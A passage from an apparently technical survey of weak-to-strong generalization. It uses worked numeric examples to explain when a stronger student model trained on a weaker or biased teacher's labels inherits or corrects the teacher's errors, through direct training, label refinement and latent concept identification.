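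A smaller loss does not always mean fewer mistakes. Take the long-answer rater again, with 40% of answers long and half of each length correct. Suppose the student's score is a constant plus one amount for correctness and another for length. The best fit to the rater's labels is 0.2 + 0.6 × correct + 0.5 × long:

| Answer | Share of answers | True label | Rater's label | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
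| Short, incorrect | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Short, correct | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Long, incorrect | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Long, correct | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |

The student's average squared error is 0.14, compared with the rater's 0.20, and this improvement of 0.06 equals the misfit. But with a pass mark of 0.5, the student still approves exactly the same answers as the rater.

### Neighbours that outvote a mistake

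A student that labels similar inputs alike may avoid some of its teacher's mistakes. Suppose it gives a film review and its paraphrases the same label. If the teacher mislabels the review but labels most of the paraphrases correctly, the student cannot copy the mistake without disagreeing with the teacher on most of the paraphrases. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses this argument to bound the student's error.

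They consider one true class at a time, and call the teacher's error rate in that class α. The bound depends on a number c, called the expansion, which measures how closely the correctly labelled inputs are connected to the mislabelled ones. Roughly, any large enough group that makes up a share p of the correctly labelled inputs must have neighbours among at least a share cp of the mislabelled ones. If the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction D of inputs and always gives neighbours the same label, its error is at most

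D + α(1 − 3c/2).

With α = 20%, D = 15% and c = 0.8, the student's error is at most 11%, so it must have corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. With c = 0.4 the limit is 23%, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. A more general version of the theorem covers students that give most inputs the same label as most of those inputs' neighbours.

This theory allows systematic error, since the teacher's mistakes can follow any fixed rule as long as α is below one half in every class. The long-answer rater meets that condition, because he approves 40% of incorrect answers. But his errors fail the expansion condition, because the neighbours of a long answer are usually long too, which puts c close to zero. The argument would apply to a student that gave a long answer and its short summary the same verdict, but such a student would fit his labels badly, so training would push it away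 from doing this.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews, using a crude teacher that compares how often the words "incredible" and "horrible" occur. The student was a simple classifier built on the features of a pretrained language model. The table gives its worst error across five training runs:

| True class | Measured expansion | Teacher's error | Limit on student's error | Student's error |
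|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Favourable reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The same student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes in one class and none, on balance, in the other. The expansion figures predicted in which class the student would improve on the teacher, but the researchers needed true labels to measure them, because they had to know which reviews the teacher had mislabelled. The result also depends on the student's features, since a student that only counted words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the teacher exactly.

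### Students that could copy the mistakes but don't

In the essay example, the student dropped the handwriting error because it had no way to express that error. Some theories predict that the student will improve on the teacher even when it could imitate the teacher perfectly.

In Wu and Sahai (2024), *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, the teacher learns from a few true labels and barely beats chance. The student fits a much larger set of the teacher's labels exactly, and it either guesses at random or approaches perfect accuracy, depending on how many labels it receives. It can succeed because the true pattern stands out more strongly in the student's features than in the teacher's, and a faint but consistent signal builds up over many labels. In some cases the same student would have failed if trained on the teacher's few true labels instead.

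The teacher's errors in this model are systematic in that the teacher is a fixed function, so it repeats them whenever it is given the same input. But they come from training on too few examples, which scatters them over a vast number of features. A preference for long answers, by contrast, is concentrated in one feature, and more labels would strengthen it along with the true signal. The proof also assumes that the features are normally distributed.

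Stopping training early is another way to avoid copying the teacher's errors. Under gradient descent, the usual training method, a student learns some patterns faster than others. In the simplest models, the fraction of a pattern learned by time t is 1 − e^(−ψt), where ψ is the speed at which the student learns that pattern. If it learns the truth at speed 1 and the teacher's errors at speed 0.01, then by time 5 it has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the errors. By time 500 it has learned more than 99% of both.

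*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses this effect in two-layer networks whose first layer is random and never trained. The teacher learns from unlimited true labels, so its only weakness is its limited number of neurons, while the student has unlimited neurons. When the target is scaled so that its average square is 1, the student's error can be no lower than the square of the teacher's, a limit that Medvedev and colleagues established in 2025. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of about 0.01, but if the student trains for too long, its error returns to 0.1.

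The limit arises because, even in this favourable setting, the student inherits the error that all such teachers share. When the target is a single pattern, the teacher's error is 0.1. Of this, 0.09 varies between teachers with different random neurons, and the student can avoid most of it by stopping training at the right time. The remaining 0.01 is the error of the average teacher, which understates the target, and the student cannot remove it by stopping at a different time.

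The results for the most common type of neuron rest on an unproved approximation, though simulations support it. When a target combines several patterns, each may need a different stopping time, which reduces the gain from early stopping. Early stopping helps only if the mistakes are slower to learn than the truth, which is doubtful when the mistake is a rule as simple as approving long answers.

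*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that stopping has a similar effect in linear regression. The student copies the teacher's error in full in the directions it has learned. In the other directions, the paper's bound gives that error a much smaller weight, which depends on a number δ set partly by the length of training. When δ = 0.1, this weight is 4% of the weight in the learned directions. The paper's guarantee that the student beats the teacher assumes that the teacher could have represented the true relationship and errs only because its training data were limited and noisy. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a teacher that is missing something the task requires.

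### Blind spots

An examiner may also err by overlooking something. Suppose a good argument adds 3 marks to an essay's true score and a weak one takes 3 away, while originality adds 2 and a lack of it takes 2 away. Quality of argument and originality are unrelated. The examiner notices only the argument, so she is off by 2 marks on every essay, a squared error of 4. A student trained on her marks learns to give originality no weight, even if it can recognise original essays, because her marks do not depend on originality. It inherits her full squared error of 4, although it would have learned to score perfectly from true labels.

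Wu and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, a student trained on the labels of the best possible teacher does as well as one trained on the truth only if the teacher can express every part of the truth that the student can. Otherwise, a gap remains even with unlimited data, proportional to the squared size of the part that only the student can express.

This reverses the earlier lesson about handwriting. A student benefits from being unable to express what the teacher wrongly adds, but gains nothing from being able to express what the teacher leaves out. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), bases a practical measure on this idea. The measure compares the two models' main features and calculates how much the student's overlap with what the teacher lacks. The student inherits the teacher's mistakes within this overlap but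 not those outside it, even if it fits them exactly on the training examples. The measure needs no labels for the task, and it correlated strongly with students' performance in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 language models. However, it assumes that the teacher learned from true labels and fell short because of its features, so it would not detect a teacher that could give the right answer but is biased against doing so.

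### Learning to predict the teacher

A more capable student is more likely to be able to express the truth, as Charikar and colleagues' theorem requires, but also the teacher's mistakes. When it can express those mistakes, its misfit falls, and the guaranteed gain falls with it. Suppose the essay student receives scanned pages instead of typed copies. With the handwriting visible, it can match the examiner's scores exactly, so its misfit drops to zero and it inherits the examiner's whole error of 5. It now judges essays less accurately than it did from the typed copies, even though it has more information.

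Language models are closer to the student with the scans. They can easily detect length, confident wording or flattery, so they can learn a teacher's bias toward any of these, and training on the labels rewards them for copying it. Somerstep and colleagues prove that direct training is inconsistent in their model of latent concepts, whereas Wu and Sahai give conditions under which it succeeds. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the teacher's errors.

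A student can also pick up its teacher's shortcuts. Photographs of cows usually show pasture and photographs of camels usually show desert, so a classifier may learn to rely on the background. Such a link is called a spurious correlation, and it fails for the minority of cows in deserts and camels in pastures. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, by Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), examines how the student is affected by the minority's share of the data, both in the examples with true labels used to train the teacher and in the unlabelled examples that the teacher then labels for the student.

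When the minority's share is the same in the teacher's and student's data, the theory predicts that the student will beat the teacher if it has enough labels. When the shares differ, the student may not beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows. If the minority was 10% of the teacher's data, the squared difference is four times as large for a student set with 50% as for one with 30%. The student can fail to beat the teacher because the teacher learned from limited data and then has to label a different mix of examples, not because either model in the theory is unable to express the truth. Experiments on several image collections supported the theory.

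Their remedy is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This consistently improved results across ten pairs of models when the two shares were far apart, and it didn't require marking which photographs belonged to the minority. The remedy depends on the student being less confident where the teacher has misled it, but a student that had learned the long-answer rater's rule perfectly would be just as confident on the examples he got wrong.

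### When the right label is in the minority

An earlier experiment shows that a student's errors depend on where its teacher's mistakes fall. Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after corrupting 20% of the labels in a class-dependent way, for example by labelling 20% of the cats as dogs. A single network reproduced the noise on new pictures, calling roughly a fifth of the cats dogs. When ten such networks voted, the noise almost disappeared. It also disappeared from a single student trained on new pictures, each labelled by one of the ten networks chosen at random.

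The networks had learned from different random samples of mistakes, so they mislabeled different cats. Voting removed most of these errors, as repeated labels did for the careless rater. The student that learned from randomly chosen networks benefited in the same way, because "cat" was still the most common label for pictures of that kind.

Kaplun and colleagues assume that the right label is the most probable one for every input. Their theorem requires more networks as the right label's lead shrinks, with a 55 to 45 split requiring 36 times as many as an 80 to 20 split. If the right label is not the most probable, no number of networks is enough.

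An overall error rate of 20% does not guarantee that lead. Suppose the teacher labels 60% of dark, blurry cats as dogs and makes few mistakes on other images. A single network is then wrong about 60% of the time on dark, blurry cats. With ties settled at random, a vote of ten networks is wrong about 73% of the time, and a vote of a hundred about 98%. Voting strengthens whichever label is more common among similar inputs, which here is the wrong one. Networks trained on the long-answer rater's labels would all approve the long, incorrect answers, so voting would change nothing.

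## Can a pretrained model correct the labels from its own knowledge?

In direct training, the student learns to copy the teacher's labels. A pretrained student can also use them to infer what kind of answer its developers want, then answer from its own knowledge. In label refinement, the student reads some of the teacher's labels, writes new answers to other questions, and then trains on those answers.

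*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a model meant to answer questions correctly in a pirate's voice. The teacher was Falcon-7B, a small language model instructed to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it replied in character but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The student, GPT-3.5, had more factual knowledge but wrote like an ordinary assistant.

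Training GPT-3.5 directly on Falcon's answers taught it the pirate style but made the content worse. The original model could list words that rhyme with "instruct", but the trained one replied in pirate talk and gave no rhymes. With refinement, GPT-3.5 received several of Falcon's answers to other questions and then answered the film question itself, keeping the pirate's voice and naming Paul Newman.

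### Answers as a mixture over concepts

The theory behind refinement starts from how language models learn from examples in a prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) prompt a model with "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". The model continues with "Polish" without being told that the task is to name nationalities. In their explanation, every pretraining document has a latent concept, such as "short biography", that affects which words are likely to come next. A model must infer this concept to predict the next word well, and it does the same with a prompt. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian account of this kind.

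In this account, the model's answers are a mixture over concepts:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | question, concept k) × P(concept k | prompt).

The sum is over the concepts k. The first factor, learned in pretraining, is what the model would answer under each concept. The examples in the prompt affect only the second factor, the weights.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a student has two concepts, and the right one starts with a weight of 30%. If each example is 1.3 times as probable under the right concept as under the other, the odds after n examples are (0.3/0.7) × 1.3ⁿ. Ten examples raise the weight to about 86%, and twenty to about 99%. A less informative teacher, whose examples have a factor of only 1.1, makes progress slower. If the teacher's answers look more like the wrong concept, the factor is below 1 and every example makes matters worse:

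| Examples in the prompt | Weight on the right concept, factor 1.3 | Factor 1.1 | Factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 61% | 41% | 20% |
| 10 | 86% | 53% | 13% |
| 20 | 99% | 74% | 5% |

Real examples vary in how informative they are. A long answer full of nautical slang may favour the pirate concept by a factor of thousands, while a one-word answer may barely favour it at all. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by multiplying the number of examples by an efficiency coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5, twenty examples would count as ten, and the weight in the first column would reach 86% instead of 99%.

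### Do language models work this way?

Xie and colleagues prove that if the right concept is distinguishable from the others, the model's most likely answer becomes the best one available as the number of examples grows. Few documents jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" as a prompt does, and these jumps can mislead the model about the concept. The information in each example must outweigh that distortion, which is easier when examples are longer. The proof also assumes that the pretraining text included the right concept.

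Experiments tested the theory on small models trained from scratch on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted, but not when the prompts came from concepts absent from pretraining. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which fits poorly with the simple arithmetic, because multiplying factors gives the same product in any order.

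Arora and colleagues repeated the exercise with similar artificial text and compared a Bayesian formula with three other curves. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the smallest error, 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best. The four did about equally well when fitted to all the data. This is modest support for the Bayesian formula, because the artificial text really was a mixture over concepts.

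The evidence from large language models is less favourable. If a Bayesian learner extends a list of examples with its own predictions, its forecasts should not drift on average (the martingale property). *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found violations of this property, according to *AutoElicit* (2024), which checks task by task whether a model behaves like a Bayesian. The concept model is therefore best treated as an approximation. Refinement can work without exact Bayesian behaviour, as long as examples push the student towards the right way of answering, but the theorems below require more than this.

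### The assumption that the student can already produce the answers

Somerstep and colleagues replace the unknown noise model with an assumption about the student. They assume that the answers they want lie in the convex hull of the student's concepts, which is the set of all weighted averages of the answers the student would give under each concept. If this holds, pretraining has supplied everything except the right weights, and the teacher's labels are needed only to find them.

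The pirate shows why this helps. Suppose we score sets of answers from 0 to 10 for pirate style and for accuracy. The student can talk plainly or like a pirate, and it gets its facts right either way, so its set is a line on which accuracy is always 10:

| Answers | Style | Accuracy | Squared distance from the wanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Student's default | 0 | 10 | 100 |
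| Teacher's | 9 | 4 | 37 |
| Halfway between the teacher's and the default | 4.5 | 7 | 39 |
| Closest to the teacher's within the student's set | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Choosing the point in the student's set that is closest to the teacher's answers removes all of the factual error and keeps the small error in style. Direct training can't do this. Developers usually limit how far direct training moves the student from its starting point, and in the 2024 model the result is a compromise between the teacher and the student's default. Every point on the line between those two is at a squared distance of at least about 31 from the wanted answers.

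In the general argument, the answers to n questions form a point in n-dimensional space. Let μ be the answers we want, μ + e the teacher's answers, and ŷ the point in the student's set closest to the teacher's answers.

The set is convex and contains μ, so moving from ŷ towards μ cannot bring the point closer to the teacher's answers. Charikar and colleagues' proof for direct training uses the same argument. Therefore |ŷ − μ|² ≤ e·(ŷ − μ). Dividing by |ŷ − μ| shows that the remaining error is no larger than the component of e in the direction from μ to ŷ.

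The student can retain only errors that point from the wanted answers towards other answers it can produce. With five concepts, the set of answers it can produce has at most four dimensions. If the teacher's errors on 1,000 questions are random and independent and have equal variance, at most 4/1,000 of their average square remains.

Charikar and colleagues' theorem uses the set of all functions the student could learn, which for a large model includes most of the teacher's mistakes. The set of averages over existing concepts is far smaller, so it excludes more errors but is also more likely to exclude the truth. If GPT-3.5 had never learned who played Billy the Kid, no weighted average of its concepts would have produced Paul Newman.

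A student may also know the answers to only some of the questions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) estimates whether the student knows the answer to each question. It uses the student's label where the student probably does, and elsewhere uses the teacher's label, smoothed over related questions. This limits the damage from wrongly assuming that the student knows the answer, but the labels for questions the student can't answer still depend on the teacher.

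### Label refinement step by step

Nobody can compute the closest point directly for a language model, because its concepts and their weights are hidden. Refinement gets around this in two ways. Any answer sampled from the original student already comes from the student's own mixture, and examples in the prompt can shift the weights. The procedure in Somerstep and colleagues is short:

1. Choose a few questions with the teacher's answers to serve as examples, and set the other questions aside.
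2. For each question set aside, write a prompt that contains the examples followed by the question. Leave out the teacher's answer to that question.
3. Sample a new answer from the original student.
4. Train the student on the new answers, without the examples, so that it answers in this way by default.

Step 2 keeps the teacher's mistake about Billy the Kid out of the prompt for that question. The other examples contain mistakes too, but they concern other facts.

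The 2024 paper proves a guarantee for a simplified student. Under each concept, the answer is a number that depends linearly on the input, plus normally distributed noise. The concepts are unrelated to one another, and the wanted answers come from just one of them. The teacher uses the right concept but either adds random noise or follows a distorted version of it, and the distortion must not resemble any other concept. The student weighs the examples by Bayes' rule as if they were independent and correct. After training on N refined labels, with n examples in each prompt, the student's expected squared error is then at most a constant times

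dσ²/N + Σ (αₖ/α\*) e^(−ρn).

Here d is the number of input features, σ² is the variance of the answers under a concept, α\* is the starting weight of the right concept, and the sum is over the wrong concepts, with starting weights αₖ. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the student refines more labels. The second comes from the weight left on wrong concepts and shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in each prompt.

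The rate ρ measures how informative each example is. For a distorted teacher, it is proportional to the square of the overlap between the teacher's version of the concept and the real one. Halving the overlap therefore quadruples the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. For a noisy teacher, the rate is inversely proportional to the total variance of its answers, so doubling that variance doubles the number of examples needed. Refinement still works with a worse teacher, only more slowly, as long as the other assumptions hold.

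Somerstep and colleagues call the independence assumption strong, and in an appendix they replace it with Xie and colleagues' more detailed model of text. They still prove that the refined answer becomes the right one as the number of examples grows, but they don't show how quickly this happens. The result also requires the difference between the right concept and each alternative, as seen in the teacher's answers, to outweigh the teacher's distortion and the effect of joining separate examples into one prompt.

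### When the mistakes look like a concept

The same appendix excludes the case where the teacher's version of the right concept is identical to another concept the student has. The student would then adopt that other concept, because Bayes' rule gives the most weight to whichever concept makes the examples most probable. In the pirate example, the student might have learned the concept of a badly informed pirate in pretraining, with a style score of 9 and an accuracy of 4. The student's set would then contain the teacher's exact answers, so choosing the closest point would remove none of the error.

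The rater who approves every long answer is close to this case. Suppose a student starts with 99% of its weight on the concept "is this answer correct?" and 1% on "is this answer correct or long?", and each concept assigns 95% probability to the label it implies. As before, a fifth of the answers are long and wrong, so a prompt with ten of the rater's labels typically includes two for such answers. Each of those two labels is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under the second concept, while the other eight fit both concepts equally well. The ten labels therefore cut the weight on correctness from 99% to 22%, and twenty typically cut it to below 0.1%. Adding examples increases the weight on the wrong concept, just as adding labels does in direct training.

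A developer who suspected a length bias could use only short answers as examples. Both concepts fit those equally well, so the weight on correctness would stay at 99%. But choosing examples this way requires knowing where the teacher is reliable, which is part of the missing noise model.

Unlike the mistake in the pirate case, the rater's errors follow a simple rule that a language model can easily represent. Falcon's factual errors were scattered, and probably no single concept would predict both John Wayne and its other wrong answers. Refinement therefore suits an ignorant teacher better than a biased one.

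Somerstep and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment on how often a model writes about women in male-dominated occupations. The labels were biographies of real women into which GPT-4o had inserted factual errors, such as calling the astronomer Vera Rubin a botanist. When the student tried to infer the values behind these labels, it picked up harmful ones, because the labels were wrong about what the women had achieved.

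They switched to a variant that shows the student one question with the teacher's answer and asks it to improve the answer, with no attempt to infer a common concept. This variant has its own weakness, because the student sees the mistake it is meant to correct. One corrupted biography described the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen as a marine biologist whose evacuation system saved the crew of a ship in the Arctic. The student corrected her profession but kept the false story about the ship.

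In the opposite variant, the student first reads a batch of the teacher's answers and describes their style in one sentence. It then answers the questions with that sentence as an instruction and no examples in view. One sentence can describe a style, such as "talks like a pirate", but is too short for a list of wrong facts. It can also describe a simple bias, such as "approves long answers", so this variant doesn't protect against simple biases.

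### The error that refinement leaves

So far, the answers we want have all come from a single concept, but in 2025 Somerstep and colleagues allowed them to come from a mix of concepts. Suppose a school wants a tutor that gives a hint 20% of the time and a full solution 80% of the time. The teacher gives hints and solutions in these proportions but writes both poorly. The student improves the teacher's answers one at a time, and has to infer whether each was meant as a hint or a solution.

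Hints are easy to recognise, but a solution with missing steps can look like a hint. The student's readings form a confusion matrix, which is a transition matrix for concepts instead of labels:

| | Student writes a hint | Student writes a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher meant a hint | 90% | 10% |
| Teacher meant a solution | 30% | 70% |

Hints make up 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of the refined answers, and solutions make up the other 58%. Each refined answer may be an excellent hint or an excellent solution, but the tutor gives more than twice as many hints as the school wanted. Refining a million answers instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of the 42% but doesn't correct it.

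Somerstep and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The concept weights in the refined answers are the true weights multiplied by the confusion matrix, so they are wrong unless the matrix leaves the true weights unchanged. Inverting the matrix, as in deconvolution, would recover the correct share, (0.42 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 20%. But the concepts are unobserved, so nobody can count how often the student misidentifies them, and the noise model is still unknown, although it now applies to the concepts instead of the labels.

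Part of the error comes from the student's own habits. If a Bayesian student has the right model of how the teacher writes, the matrix above implies that it gives hints 75% of the time by default, because that is the only share the matrix leaves unchanged. Refinement has lowered this share to 42%, which is 60% of the way to the 20% that the school wants. A student that could not tell hints from solutions at all would stay at 75%.

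The size of the error can also vary with the question. In the 2025 model, the weight on a wrong concept falls exponentially with the squared distance between the answers the teacher would give under that concept and under the right one. If a question's hint and solution are nearly the same, the student keeps its default. If the teacher's answers are far from what the student expects under the right concept, the error can remain large even when the concepts are easy to tell apart.

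### How refinement can both succeed and fail

The two papers appear to contradict each other. The 2024 paper proves that refinement overcomes the limits of direct training, and the 2025 paper, by several of the same people, proves that refinement keeps an irreducible error. Both theorems can be true because they make different assumptions:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted answers | Come from one concept | May mix several concepts |
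| What grows without limit | Refined labels and examples in each prompt | Data from the teacher and the student, with a fixed number of examples in each prompt |
| Error in the limit | Zero | Usually above zero |

For a single concept, the two papers describe the same error. With a factor of 1.3 and ten examples per prompt, about 14% of the weight remains on the wrong concept. In the 2024 analysis, this error goes away as the prompt gets longer. The 2025 analysis keeps the prompt at ten examples and increases the number of questions instead, so the 14% remains and the estimate is inconsistent.

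A fixed number of examples is closer to practice. In their 2024 experiments, Somerstep and colleagues used five examples per prompt for the pirate and two or three for mathematics problems, to keep those prompts from getting too long. If each example favours the right concept by a factor of 1.3, five examples would leave 39% of the weight on the wrong concept. At a factor of 10, five would leave about 0.002%, and the irreducible error would hardly matter. The practical importance of the 2025 result therefore depends on how clearly the teacher's answers reveal the concept.

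Longer prompts help if all the examples in a prompt come from the same concept as the answer the student should write, because the student then misidentifies the concept less often. They can do harm if the wanted answers mix concepts and each prompt contains a mixture. Suppose a prompt holds four hints and sixteen solutions, and each example favours its own kind by 3 to 1. If the student treats the whole prompt as a single concept, the odds in favour of solutions are 3¹² to 1, or about 530,000 to 1, and the share of hints goes from too high to nearly zero. A student that had learned "one hint for every four solutions" as a separate concept would avoid this, but the developer would have to assume that it had. The 2025 paper's remedy is to estimate the student's concepts and the teacher's weights separately, so that the weights no longer depend on how the student interprets a prompt.

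## Can identifying a pretrained model's hidden concepts remove the teacher's bias?

Refinement gets the concept weights wrong because the student has to guess, one prompt at a time, which concept the teacher meant. Latent concept identification estimates the weights from all the teacher's answers together. Somerstep and colleagues presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025, with a proof that it can converge to the wanted answers where direct training and refinement do not. The procedure has four steps:

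1. Fit the student's mixture. Collect the student's default answers to many questions, and estimate how it answers under each concept (its components) and how often it uses each concept (its weights).
2. Fit the teacher's mixture in the same way, using the teacher's labels.
3. Match each of the teacher's components to the student component it most resembles.
4. Combine the student's components with the teacher's weights.

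For the school that wants a tutor to give hints 20% of the time, the result would be:

| | Share of hints | Share of solutions | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student by default | 75% | 25% | Good |
| Teacher | 20% | 80% | Poor |
| Combination | 20% | 80% | Good |

Refinement produced too many hints because the student misclassified some of the teacher's poor solutions as hints. A mixture fitted to the teacher's answers also estimates how many of the teacher's solutions resemble hints, and this estimate can be used to correct the number of hints.

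Many combinations of true shares and error rates produce the same number of answers that look like hints, so that number alone can't separate them. To do so, the researcher needs either a known form for the answers under each concept or several independent readings of each answer, as in Kruskal's condition.

### What the teacher must get right

The final estimate contains none of the teacher's components, which the researcher uses for the match in step 3 and can then discard. This works because the teacher in Somerstep and colleagues' model uses each concept as often as it should, though it may answer badly under that concept. A teacher who writes terrible hints 20% of the time gives the hint concept the same weight as one who writes excellent hints 20% of the time.

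The procedure replaces the unknown noise model with four assumptions:

- The student can already answer well under every concept that the task needs, and only its weights are wrong.
- The teacher uses the concepts in the wanted proportions.
- The answers under each concept follow a known type of distribution, such as a normal distribution around a linear function of the input. The teacher's answers follow the same type with different parameters.
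- The teacher's version of each concept is closer to the right concept than to any other, by some margin.

How often the teacher gives each kind of response matters as much as what the student knows. If the teacher gives hints half the time because they are quicker to write, the student will also give hints half the time. The rater who approves every long answer is a more serious case. The concept "correct or long" fits his ratings perfectly, so a student that has this concept will adopt it.

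The model allows the weights to vary with the question, since hints are more likely for some questions than others. But it also assumes that the overall mix of questions is the same for the student's default answers and for the new task. These two features are hard to combine, because if pupils who need hints ask different questions from pupils who need solutions, cutting the share of hints from 75% to 20% should also change the mix of questions. None of the four steps relies on the mix staying the same, so dropping that assumption seems harmless.

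### An example in three dimensions

Suppose a student model marks essays on three features: style, argument and length. Each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and is unrelated to the other two. A marking rule is a list of three coefficients, one per feature. The student has two concepts, each with its own marking rule. It marks on style alone, (1, 0, 0), 70% of the time, and on argument alone, (0, 1, 0), 30% of the time. The school wants it to mark on argument alone.

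The teacher tries to grade the argument but also rewards length, so its rule is (0, 0.8, 0.6). This setting is a case of the linear model in Somerstep et al. (2024).

The excess squared error of a rule is the average squared difference between the marks it gives and the marks the school wants, leaving aside random variation. Because the average square of each feature is 1/3, this error is a third of the sum of squared differences between the rule's coefficients and the school's. The teacher's error is (0² + 0.2² + 0.6²)/3 = 0.133. The student's default marks have average coefficients of (0.7, 0.3, 0), which gives an error of 0.327.

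Given enough data, step 1 recovers the student's two concepts. Step 2 finds that all the teacher's marks come from one component, (0, 0.8, 0.6). Its squared distance is 0.4 from the argument concept and 2.0 from the style concept, so step 3 matches it to argument. Step 4 puts all the weight on the student's own argument concept, (0, 1, 0), and the error is zero. The teacher's preference for length disappears because neither of the student's concepts includes it.

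The search in step 3 has to start from the teacher's components. If it started from the student's concepts, both concepts would match the teacher's only component and receive equal weight, which would give an error of 0.167.

### Why direct training stays wrong

With unlimited labels and nothing holding the student near its starting point, direct training would give it the teacher's rule, which has an error of 0.133. If developers keep the student close to its starting point, it learns a blend of the teacher's rule and its own default. The best blend is 76% teacher and 24% default, or roughly (0.17, 0.68, 0.46). Its error is 0.113, which more labels will not reduce, and developers would need to know the right rule to choose the 76%.

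Squared loss compares the student's average mark with the teacher's label. Direct training can change the components as well as the weights, so it can fit the teacher's preference for length by adding length to the student's rule. If training could change only the weights, it would find the closest weighted average of the student's existing concepts, which is (0.1, 0.9, 0), with an error of 0.007.

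For any blend, let e_S be the error of the student's default, e_T the teacher's error and η the share of the default in the blend. Expanding the square gives the squared error of the blend:

η²|e_S|² + (1 − η)²|e_T|² + 2η(1 − η) e_S·e_T.

The 2025 paper gives a different expression as a lower bound on the error of direct training, with η instead of η² in the first term and no factor of 2 in the last. The same errors appear in the last line of the proof, although the line before it leads to the formula above. The printed expression gives 0.163 for the best blend, which is more than the blend's actual error of 0.113, so it cannot be a lower bound. It would also imply that no blend can do better than copying the teacher. The corresponding bound in the 2024 paper has the correct squares and lacks only the factor of 2. It is still a valid lower bound because the last term is never negative under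 that paper's assumptions.

With the corrected formula, direct training is still inconsistent unless the two errors point in exactly opposite directions. A teacher with the rule (−0.35, 1.35, 0) would meet this condition, since it undervalues style while the default overvalues it. One third of the default plus two thirds of this teacher's rule equals (0, 1, 0). But without true labels, a developer could not tell that this blend was the right one.

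### Telling the concepts apart

Identification requires that only one set of components and weights fit the student's answers. *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026) gives the standard condition for this, linear independence, which means that no component is a weighted sum of the others.

Suppose the tutor has a third concept, "toss a coin to choose between a hint and a solution". A tutor that gives hints 20% of the time might put 20% of its weight on hints and 80% on solutions, or it might put 40% on the coin toss and 60% on solutions. Both produce hints and solutions in the same proportions, so no amount of data can determine the weights.

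Somerstep and colleagues prove that their mixture is identifiable if the answers under different concepts are linearly independent and the types of question that go with each concept are too. The order of the concepts is still arbitrary, so the procedure needs a matching step.

The condition concerns whole distributions of answers, which carry more information than averages. Say the student has a third marking concept, (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives equal credit for style and argument. Under this concept, an essay with a style score of 1 and an argument score of −1 gets a mark near 0. A student that switches evenly between marking style and marking argument would give the essay a mark near 1 in half of cases and near −1 in the rest. The average is the same, but the marks have two peaks instead of one. If the random variation in marks is much larger than 1, the peaks merge, and telling the two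 explanations apart takes far more data.

Yes-or-no answers to a single question have no such peaks. A student that says "yes" 60% of the time may be switching between two concepts that always disagree, or it may be using one concept and be unsure of the answer. Comparing answers to many questions helps only if the researcher knows something about how a concept's answers vary from question to question.

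For text, Somerstep and colleagues use the model from Xie and colleagues' work on prompts. In this hidden Markov model, each word depends on a hidden state, and each concept has its own probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In a short biography, the states might be the person's name, nationality and occupation. The proof assumes that every state has an anchor word, which only that state can produce. An anchor word reveals the hidden state much as an anchor point reveals the true label. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is fairly strong. Most words can appear in many roles.

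A passage made up of anchor words reveals its whole sequence of states. If two concepts have different probabilities of moving between states, the proof uses a loop of states that is more probable under one of them. Suppose a loop has a probability of 0.3 under one concept and 0.2 under the other. A passage that goes round the loop ten times is about 58 times as probable under the first concept, and one that goes round twenty times is more than 3,000 times as probable. Because this ratio changes with the passage's length, no fixed weights can make the two concepts cancel out at every length. The argument requires passages of unlimited length and states that the text can return to.

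### Consistency, and how much data it takes

The consistency proof takes it as given that both fits converge to the right components and weights. It then has three steps:

1. As the data grow, the estimated components come close to the real ones.
2. Once the estimation errors are small compared with the margin between the right match and the next best, step 3 of the procedure matches every component correctly.
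3. The final estimate changes smoothly with the fitted components and weights, so its error shrinks at the same rate as theirs.

Neither set of data would be enough alone, because the student's answers have the wrong weights and the teacher's labels have the wrong components. The procedure therefore meets the two conditions Somerstep and colleagues set for a genuine success.

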